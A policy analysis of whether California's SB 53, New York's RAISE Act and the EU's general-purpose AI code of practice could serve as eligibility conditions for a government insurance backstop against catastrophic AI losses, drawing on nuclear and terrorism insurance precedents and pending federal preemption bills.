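# California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice as entry tests for a public AI insurance backstop

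## What a public backstop for AI losses is, and the three sets of rules

A public insurance backstop is a government's promise to pay insured losses above the amount that private insurers and the industry bear. Governments have made such promises for nuclear accidents and terrorism, where one event can cost more than insurers are willing to cover. Several authors now propose a backstop for disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI), on the scale of a collapsed power grid or an engineered epidemic. Most of them want developers to accept safety measures in return for the public's money.

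An exchange of that kind needs an entry test, which sets the conditions an applicant must meet before the backstop can cover its losses. Three sets of rules for developers of the most capable models already exist, and the designers of a scheme could in principle refer to them instead of drafting their own. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state statutes. The European rules are the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the underlying duties in the EU AI Act.

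### How a layered backstop works

The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States law on liability for nuclear accidents, which divides a loss into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government is the layer above both. Reactor operators owe the $13 billion only after an accident, through retrospective assessments, rather than keeping it in a fund, so an operator whose own plant ran safely still pays a share.

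On these figures, if an accident cost $5 billion, insurers would pay $500 million, the operators would pay $4.5 billion and taxpayers would pay nothing. An accident costing $20 billion would exhaust both private layers and leave about $6.5 billion uncovered. It is uncertain who would pay that remainder. The statute caps the industry's liability and commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, but this commitment is political and has no fixed sum.

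The order of payment matters because everyone below the government loses their own money first. Trout and colleagues credit the arrangement with drawing private insurers into a market they would otherwise have avoided, and say it has earned the government modest net revenue. They are much more critical of the federal terrorism insurance program, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

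*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a comparable structure for AI. Private insurers would cover the first layer of losses. Above them might come a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, through which the frontier developers would insure one another. The government would cover losses beyond that. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the proposal as having about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* the $500 million figure belongs to the nuclear scheme, and the proportions of the AI diagram are labeled illustrative. Neither work derives the size of an AI layer from loss data.

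Trout and colleagues estimate roughly where private insurance capacity ends. They expect catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. They call risks above about $50 billion "societal-scale" and regard them as nearly uninsurable by conventional private markets.

The coverage available today is far below those amounts. CSIS puts the top limits of specialty AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and cites reports that OpenAI's total cover is limited to about $300 million. Anthropic's registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers also stay solvent by spreading independent risks, and AI losses may not be independent.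 According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance.

Private investors could also help fill the gap. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high yield but lose their capital if a defined disaster happens. By their estimates, the market would be small at first. They assume an expected annual loss of 2 percent of the capital and a risk premium of four to six times that loss, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. Five developers paying $10 million each per year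 would then support $350 million to $500 million of protection. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even that is well short of the industry layer in the nuclear scheme, so the bonds look more like a supplement to a public backstop than a replacement.

### Why public cover comes with conditions

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A developer that knows the government will pay for damage above some amount has less reason to spend money preventing the largest accidents, or to hold back a model it has doubts about.

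Adverse selection arises when an insurer cannot tell careful applicants from careless ones and charges them all the same price. The careful ones find the price too high and don't buy coverage. The customers who remain are the most likely to file a claim.

Private insurers have ways of dealing with both. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists safety standards as a condition of cover, premiums that fall when the customer takes precautions, audits, and the right to refuse a claim after gross negligence. Premiums are the weakest of these for AI catastrophes, because nobody has the loss records to calculate them and the technology changes faster than records could accumulate. Trout therefore wants insurers to require customers to meet a robust safety standard before issuing a policy. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a government, which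 would cover the rarest and largest losses, where pricing is hardest.

Trout argues that whether an AI backstop would make developers more careless depends on the incentives they already face. Developers are racing one another for a very large market, competitors get much of the benefit of any safety research a company pays for, and a company facing damages beyond its assets can go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. Trout and colleagues add that the government is already an insurer of last resort, since it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. On this view, the moral hazard already exists and developers pay nothing for the implicit insurance, so a formal backstop would give the government something to bargain with.

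The argument is persuasive about the starting point, but whether a backstop would improve on it depends on the terms. A backstop with weak conditions would replace a vague expectation of rescue with a firm right to one, and developers would give up nothing in return. Trout (2025) concedes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that good design could raise minimum safety standards, while poor design would create "severe moral hazard." Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout was answering in his 2026 essay, doubt that insurance improves safety here, because they think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that rewards precautions. If they are right, the government could not rely on the insurers beneath it to police developers and would have to depend more on its own entry test.

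### What the proposals ask of an applicant

The proposals differ considerably in their conditions. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would use risk-based fees in place of an entry test. He would require every developer to buy an indemnity from the government, which addresses adverse selection because nobody can opt out. Fees would vary with risk, so a careless developer would pay more. Since no loss data exist, he would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them. The fees would help pay for safety research.

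*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), an April 2025 working paper later published in a law journal, proposes mandatory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run risk pool, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against extreme losses. Unlike the nuclear pool, this one would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses. Oversight would rely on "adaptive eligibility criteria," which implies conditions of access that the scheme can revise as the technology changes. The abstract names no law or standard that would supply these criteria. In the published version, Stetler reviews regulatory efforts in the EU and California and argues that existing institutions are not equipped for risks of this kind. That argument is in tension with any plan to treat compliance with existing rules as sufficient.

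Trout and colleagues come closest to describing the bargain. They write that a government that commits in advance can set conditions in return, such as security requirements, transparency mandates and premium contributions. The government could also give insurers information that no private tester has, such as summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological or cyber weapons. They present this as a preliminary sketch and do not say which security requirements they mean or who would check them.

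The CSIS paper has the most to say about timing and the least about conditions. Allen wants Congress to prepare a backstop modeled on Price-Anderson in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, then a map of which losses insurers actually exclude, and only then federal cover. He argues that if Congress authorizes a backstop before the data exist, it does so "in the dark." He also wants the statute to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. As a warning, he cites the drug company Merck, which spent years in litigation with its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

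Allen's backstop recommendation sets no safety condition for access. It relies on the layers of coverage to keep insurers and developers careful, since federal money would pay only after theirs. Allen also recommends government licenses for private bodies that verify AI systems, but as a separate measure. He argues that if private insurers can cope, the backstop will never pay out and will therefore cost nothing. He leaves out moral hazard, since even a backstop that never pays out can change how carefully a developer behaves while it is in place.

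Much of the detailed work in this literature comes from people with a stake in the market they describe, though that does not refute their arguments. Cristian Trout, lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, a safety standard that its customers must certify against. The report discloses this. AIUC could gain from public cover above its policies and from a scheme that adopted a private standard. Trout did the research behind his 2025 paper before he joined the company. Fathom, a nonprofit, paid for the CSIS paper and developed the model of licensed verifiers that the paper recommends. A member of Fathom's staff also co-wrote the AIUC-led report, and Allen relies on that report for his account of the backstop, so the two works are not independent endorsements of the idea.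 Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk.

As of October 2026, no government appears to have enacted an AI backstop. Some American industry officials have called for one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, but Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* says the competing AI proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon. Existing schemes cover only a few AI losses. The terrorism program applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as acts of terrorism, so an attack that used AI might qualify, but an accident would not. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend that program through 2034, according to Snape's *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*. China has gone furthest in using the state to expand cover. In March 2026, four of its government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national risk-reserve system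 to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. CSIS describes this as a tool for speeding adoption, with pilot zones in three regions. Such a reserve is less than a promise to pay catastrophic losses above the layer that industry covers.

### The three sets of rules

SB 53 is a California statute, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, which must publish a safety framework stating how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also lists requirements for transparency reports on new models, incident reports to the state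 and protection for whistleblowers. The law is a reduced version of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required annual independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is also a statute, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment with the final text on 27 March 2026. The amendment moved the law much closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the two laws now use the same language for the safety framework. Descriptions from 2025 are therefore out of date. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's account of SB 53 compares it with an earlier text of the RAISE Act that had different thresholds and far higher penalties. New York's law also creates an office with power to make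 further rules within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's insurers.

Unlike the two state laws, the EU code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to give providers of general-purpose models a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for these providers have applied since August 2025. A company may decline to sign the code and show compliance by other means, but it must still meet the Act's duties. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. CSIS considers the delay a serious weakening of the Act but confirms that the rules for general-purpose models still apply.

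The state laws may not keep their present form for long. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would set aside for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft would keep much of their substance. The Institute for Law & AI finds its transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its key definitions largely match. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published the same week, would also carry the content of the state laws into federal law and displace the states. Khan (2026) analyzes it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

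### The case for borrowing the rules

A backstop that accepted the documents these laws require would add little to a developer's costs, and its officials could start with material that is largely public. Large developers must publish safety frameworks in California now and in New York from January 2027, with yearly updates. Much of the paperwork overlaps. For instance, a developer can meet the RAISE Act's duty to publish a transparency report by including the same information in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly release with a new model.

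A new standard would take much longer. CSIS finds no widely accepted method for assessing the risk of a deployed AI system in terms an insurer can price, and it estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Connecticut's pilot for licensed verifiers, enacted in June 2026, will run for several years starting in July 2027. Trout and colleagues point out that a detailed AI standard needs constant revision, while an abstract one that refers to the state of the art gives auditors little to check. Legislators have already settled some contested definitions, which a scheme could borrow instead of debating them again.

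It also helps that the rules are converging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in American state bills and international approaches. A developer that operates in California, New York and Europe will do broadly similar work under all three sets of rules, so one entry test could draw on them without requiring three unrelated compliance programs. Using rules written by public bodies has advantages too. Trout and colleagues observe that American courts prefer free, publicly available frameworks, especially those from a government body, when they judge whether a company took reasonable care. Rules from a legislature also avoid the conflict of interest that would arise if an insurer wrote the test for public money that covers losses beyond its own policies.

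These are good reasons to start from the existing rules, but they are not evidence that a developer which complies is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The government would need that evidence before it took on the risk. Legislators wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely to make developers disclose what they do.

No published proposal appears to name these three regimes as the entry test for a backstop. In his 2026 essay, Trout welcomes SB 53 because disclosure makes it harder for insurers and policyholders to hide bad news, but he does not make compliance a condition of public cover. A footnote in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes closest, calling the EU code a contender among the standards that insurers might use. The report sets the code aside because the code deals with underlying models, while the report deals with companies that build and use AI agents. That reason would not apply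 to a backstop for frontier developers, which would insure the makers of those models.

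## How an insurance scheme would write existing AI rules into its entry conditions

Congress could borrow one of the three sets of rules in a single line, by offering cover to "any developer that complies with California's SB 53," but wording that short would cause trouble later. If the policyholder is a hospital that uses a model, it isn't clear whose compliance matters. The line also doesn't specify when the developer must comply or who decides whether it does. California might amend SB 53, or Congress might override it, after the scheme starts.

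### Who must pass, when, and who decides

All three sets of rules place their duties on companies that develop models. They suit a backstop that insures developers, who can comply directly. They suit a backstop above ordinary business insurance much less well, because a hospital or a bank normally has no safety framework to publish. Some businesses that adapt models may be exceptions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide to the RAISE Act, advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the Act covers them.

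The scheme could require an ordinary business to use only models from compliant developers. But the business can't inspect a developer's internal practices, and it could lose its cover because a developer in another state sent a regulator an inaccurate report. It would be fairer to pay the business and let the government recover the money from the developer. Alternatively, the scheme could require the insurer to check the developer's compliance before the government backs the policy. The insurer pays before the government does, so it has some reason to check carefully, although it also wants to sell the policy.

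A check at entry is easiest to run, but it goes out of date quickly because a developer may release several models in one policy year. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. According to Cooley, both also require large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A scheme could therefore review a developer at each annual renewal and at each release, using documents the developer already has to produce.

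A test at the time of loss would give the developer a reason to comply all year, since it could lose its cover after a lapse. It would also produce the worst disputes. After a disaster, the government's lawyers would search years of filings for an error while the injured waited for payment, and few large companies could show a perfect record. The statute would also have to specify when the developer must have complied. If a model released in 2027 causes harm in 2029, the requirement could apply at release, at the time of the harm or throughout.

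Neither state law gives developers a certificate of compliance to show an insurer. New York's comes closest. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and the regulator must publish a list of the companies that have filed. But the statement covers only corporate names, addresses, certain owners and contacts, so a place on the list would not show whether a company's models are safe. The scheme would have to decide for itself whether a developer complies, or appoint someone else to decide. Otherwise it would be relying on the developer's word until a regulator or court found a breach.

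### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference adopts a law as it stood on a named date, so later amendments do not affect the scheme. A moving reference also adopts later amendments, so the entry test changes whenever lawmakers amend the law, even if nobody running the scheme has agreed to the change.

Federal law uses both fixed and moving references. An agency that writes a private technical standard into its regulations must name the edition, and a newer edition has no force until the agency amends the regulation. Anyone can then find out exactly what the rule requires, though an old edition may stay in force long after the industry has adopted a newer one. The Assimilative Crimes Act uses a moving reference. On federal land such as a military base, it applies the surrounding state's criminal law as it stands on the day of the offense. The Supreme Court upheld this in *United States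 v. Sharpnack* (1958), even though the state law in that case was newer than the federal Act.

The RAISE Act shows how much an AI law can change within months. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she attached a memo announcing an agreement with the legislature on what she called "certain clarifications." DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces her description, which mentions standardized frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office. The amendment she signed in March 2026 also removed two of the law's strongest provisions. The table is based on Cooley's comparison of the texts.

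| Provision | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $5 million in computing costs on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total | More than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
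| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Limit on release | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Regulator | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

If Congress had created a backstop in January 2026 with the RAISE Act as its entry test, a moving reference would have removed the scheme's annual audit and its limit on dangerous releases within three months, when New York amended the act. New York's lawmakers had no duty to consider how the amendment would affect federal taxpayers. Some of the changes would have helped the scheme, such as the lower threshold for deaths and injuries and the requirement to report an incident within 24 hours when it poses an imminent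 risk of death or serious injury.

With a fixed reference, the scheme would have kept the audit, but only as its own condition. New York would no longer have had an official to receive the report or penalize a company that skipped the audit, so the federal scheme would have needed staff to do both. It would also have kept the old definition of a covered company, so a developer that had spent $150 million on computing but earned only $200 million a year would have owed the scheme duties that its state no longer imposed.

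A reference without a date would be worse than either. The CSIS paper on insurers' retreat from AI, published in September 2026, still lists New York among the states that require third-party audits, about six months after the amendment removed the requirement. A statute that named "the RAISE Act" without specifying the version would risk the same confusion, and the parties would discover it only after a claim had been made.

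New York's law can also change without another vote. The new office may make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and Cooley finds no equivalent power in SB 53. A scheme that referred to the RAISE Act would need to specify whether it included the office's rules. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend updates. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations before the definitions changed, so they would give a federal scheme some warning.

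SB 53 also offers a useful way to borrow another government's rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard can then meet California's reporting duty by complying with that standard. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. The RAISE Act has a similar provision, under which the developer must send New York a copy of any federal report at the same time. Both laws allow this substitution only for incident reporting.

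A backstop could use this method for its whole entry test. The statute would list the protections the government wants, and a named official would decide which version of which law provides them. When a state amended its law, the official would have to accept or reject the new text. Annual policies could make the change orderly, with each policy applying the version in force when it began and any new version taking effect at renewal. This takes more work than a moving reference, but an official accountable for public money would approve each change.

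### What earlier federal schemes required

Price-Anderson makes financial protection a condition of the existing federal license that every commercial reactor needs to operate. Before issuing that license, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. One federal review therefore serves for both licensing and entry to the scheme. The protection also covers other companies that may be liable for an accident, such as suppliers, without a separate test for each. The commission can tighten its rules during a plant's life, so the standard can change, but the same government controls that standard and promised to act if the private money ran out.

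SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't lead to a safety approval. New York's filing requirement looks a little like a license, because a large developer can't lawfully operate without filing, but the state makes no safety finding before it accepts the statement. A backstop that used either law as its entry test would tie coverage to a legal requirement, as Price-Anderson does, but without the inspection that makes that tie valuable.

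Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security examines antiterrorism products itself. Congress passed the Act because it feared the threat of lawsuits would keep companies from selling such technology. A seller applies to the department, which reviews evidence about the product's effectiveness and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If the department approves the product, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount. A higher grade of protection requires a finding that the product performs as intended and is safe for its intended use. The Act limits liability but does not insure anyone, so victims may receive less than they would without it.

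Under the department's regulations, an approval lasts five to eight years, but it ends early if the seller changes the product in a way that could significantly reduce its safety or effectiveness. Units sold while the approval was valid stay protected after it ends. An AI scheme could sensibly copy the rule about changes, since developers modify their models constantly. The department's examination would be harder to copy, because officials can test a bomb detector on its one job, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single intended one. CSIS nevertheless recommends a federal qualification framework modeled on the SAFETY Act, in which independent verification organizations would do the work that the department does for antiterrorism products.

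The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act places its conditions on insurers, so an office tower doesn't have to pass a federal security test before its policy qualifies. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in an essay proposing a similar program for AI, explain that certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers and must pay a deductible, set as a percentage of their premiums, before they can receive federal money. The government then pays most of the remaining losses above a threshold. If total losses stay below a statutory limit, it must later recover some or all of what it spent through surcharges on premiums.

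Insurers must also answer an annual data call, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks each insurer to estimate its losses. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and the response rate among relevant firms is at least 90 percent. Carpenter and colleagues put the program's outlays at $4 million to $7 million a year. They want a similar data call for AI because insurers have so little loss history. Such estimates would help the government decide how large its layer should be and what to charge for it, but it couldn't use them to identify careless developers.

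The terrorism program does borrow from the states in one respect. An insurer generally qualifies because a state has licensed or admitted it to sell insurance, and the states may change their licensing rules without asking Congress. This moving reference to state law works because state insurance departments examine a company's finances before they license it and keep supervising it afterward. A license therefore gives a federal payer information it wants about an insurer, whereas registration under the RAISE Act would give it very little about an AI developer.

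### What signing the EU code means in law

The EU code of practice is harder to use as an entry condition than a statute, because a company can comply with the EU AI Act without signing the code. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The European Commission and a board of member-state representatives judged the code adequate for this purpose in August 2025. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

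The code has this role only until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request and the EU publishes in its Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Following the code is a recognized way to show compliance, but it creates no such presumption, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has not met its duties.

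If the backstop made signing the EU code its entry test, it would be relying on a promise to follow the code, and it would turn away a company that had declined to sign but had satisfied the Commission another way. Requiring compliance with the AI Act's safety duties would avoid both problems, but those duties are broad, and most of the practical detail is in the code. It would be better to copy the measures the scheme wants from the code's Safety and Security chapter into its own conditions and apply them to every applicant, whether or not it has signed. Those conditions would keep their meaning after a harmonised standard replaced the code, but the scheme would have to revise them as developers' practices in Europe changed.

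### Whether a US scheme could rely on another government's rules

Congress has wide freedom to borrow rules from other governments. In *Sharpnack*, the Court let Congress adopt state criminal laws that didn't yet exist, even though people's liberty was at stake. A voluntary insurance program should be easier to defend. An agency has less freedom. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may not hand its decisions to outside bodies, including other governments, unless Congress has authorized it. The court accepted that an agency may reasonably make its own approval depend on another body's decision, such as a local permit. A backstop statute should therefore say expressly that the administrator may rely on findings from California, New York or the EU, and should leave the final decision on cover with the administrator.

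Foreign rules raise more practical difficulties. Americans have no vote on amendments to the EU code, and the EU has already changed its AI legislation under pressure by postponing the high-risk rules. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has no duty to tell an American insurer whether a signatory complies, and the AI Act restricts what it may disclose about companies. There is also political resistance. CSIS presents it as a merit that none of its recommendations requires "importing the European compliance model." If Congress enacted a fixed copy of selected measures, the text would be American law, which would meet most of these objections.

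Federal programs routinely rely on state law. The main danger to a scheme that borrowed from California or New York would be federal preemption, since parts of the federal government have spent the past year trying to override those states' laws.

### Federal threats to the state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it denied part of a federal broadband fund to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on lawsuits and pressure on states.

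DWT expects two constitutional arguments against the RAISE Act. The federal government could argue that compulsory safety disclosures violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, or that New York is regulating commerce beyond its borders. If Congress wrote the same duties into a backstop, the commerce argument would no longer apply, because that limit binds only states. The speech argument would weaken, since companies could choose not to apply for the insurance. However, courts sometimes strike down conditions on public benefits that burden speech.

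Pressure has changed state AI legislation faster than litigation has. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a milder, notice-based one in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In Utah, a bill resembling SB 53 cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed," and the bill died. An insurance scheme whose entry conditions change whenever a state law is amended would be exposed to this kind of pressure too.

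Only Congress can clearly override the state laws, and members have proposed several ways to do it. The first was the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that would freeze state laws about model development for three years. *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) reports that a state could not require tests before a model's release but could still regulate how people use AI. CSIS places New York's duties close to the line between the two and notes that no published analysis had mapped the state laws against it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI but judges it harmful on balance because its preemption is so broad. A letter from 203 state lawmakers also opposed the freeze.

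Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. Its narrower preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the clause's targets, so the word "new" apparently does not exempt laws already on the books. The three areas cover nearly everything in the state laws that would be worth borrowing for a backstop.

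The bill would replace them with a federal standard. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and could later raise the thresholds for coverage. Unlike either current state law, the bill would let a backstop refer to those requirements and leave a federal official to update them, much as Price-Anderson relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

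Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a competing draft, the AEGIS Act, to congressional offices in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private text that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the draft has stronger preemption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the draft pretty reasonable but also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no power to make rules and a weaker power to shut down a model in an emergency. The lack of rulemaking power matters more to a backstop, because only Congress could update the federal standard it would use.

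Anthropic has promised to revise the preemption language. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says states should keep a role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down a model (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He still favors common federal standards for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. The revised draft might therefore still preempt the parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that an entry test would use most.

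### The position in December 2026

After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she released a new summary of the bill. The revised bill would turn the preemption clause into a floor, overriding only state laws less protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

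None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Anthropic's text had no announced sponsor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto the new version. SB 53 remained in force, and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

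A federal floor would suit an insurance scheme that borrows state rules better than the original clause would, but someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast raises this question in its article on the privacy group EPIC. SB 53 does not require audits, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced requires one every year. New York requires ownership disclosures that the federal bill may lack. A court comparing the laws provision by provision might keep parts of each, and an entry test that simply named SB 53 or the RAISE Act would then refer only to the parts of that law still in force.

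Full preemption would do more damage, because a moving reference could then point to a law that no state may enforce, and the offices that receive the reports might stop collecting them. A fixed copy of the duties in the backstop statute would survive, because applicants would owe them to the federal scheme rather than to California or New York. Congress would have to name a federal office to receive the documents, and it could let that office accept compliance with a later federal law instead, as SB 53 already does for incident reports.

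## Which companies the rules cover

A backstop statute that copied the state laws would also adopt their thresholds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a company based on the computing power it used to train a model, and they reserve their heavier duties for companies with high revenue. The EU AI Act sets a lower computing threshold and ignores revenue. Legislators chose these thresholds to decide which companies to regulate, and those may not be the same companies whose losses the public would cover under a backstop.

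### Computing power in the two state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, both set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power, so its duties can begin before it has a product.

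A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's internal numerical values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) the model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the state threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about one thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek presented V3 as comparable to the leading closed models of the time.

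Computing power is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train more efficiently. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, makes the problem worse because the small model gains abilities that it would not have gained from its own training computing alone. New York's 2025 text expressly covered some distilled models, but the amended text doesn't mention them. Neither state law specifies whether the computing used to train the large model counts toward the small model's total.

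Meta's Muse Glimmer is a current example. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a distilled model with 30 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, it would need more than 550 trillion training tokens to cross 10^26 operations by itself, about 37 times as many as Llama 3.1 used.

### Revenue and the heavier duties

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also forbids every frontier developer to silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The RAISE Act lacks this protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

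An insurer would learn very little from the basic transparency report, which doesn't have to mention how dangerous the model might be. The report contains a web address, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

Only a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments in its transparency reports and send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state. In both states, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to file a required incident report would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek those penalties against it.

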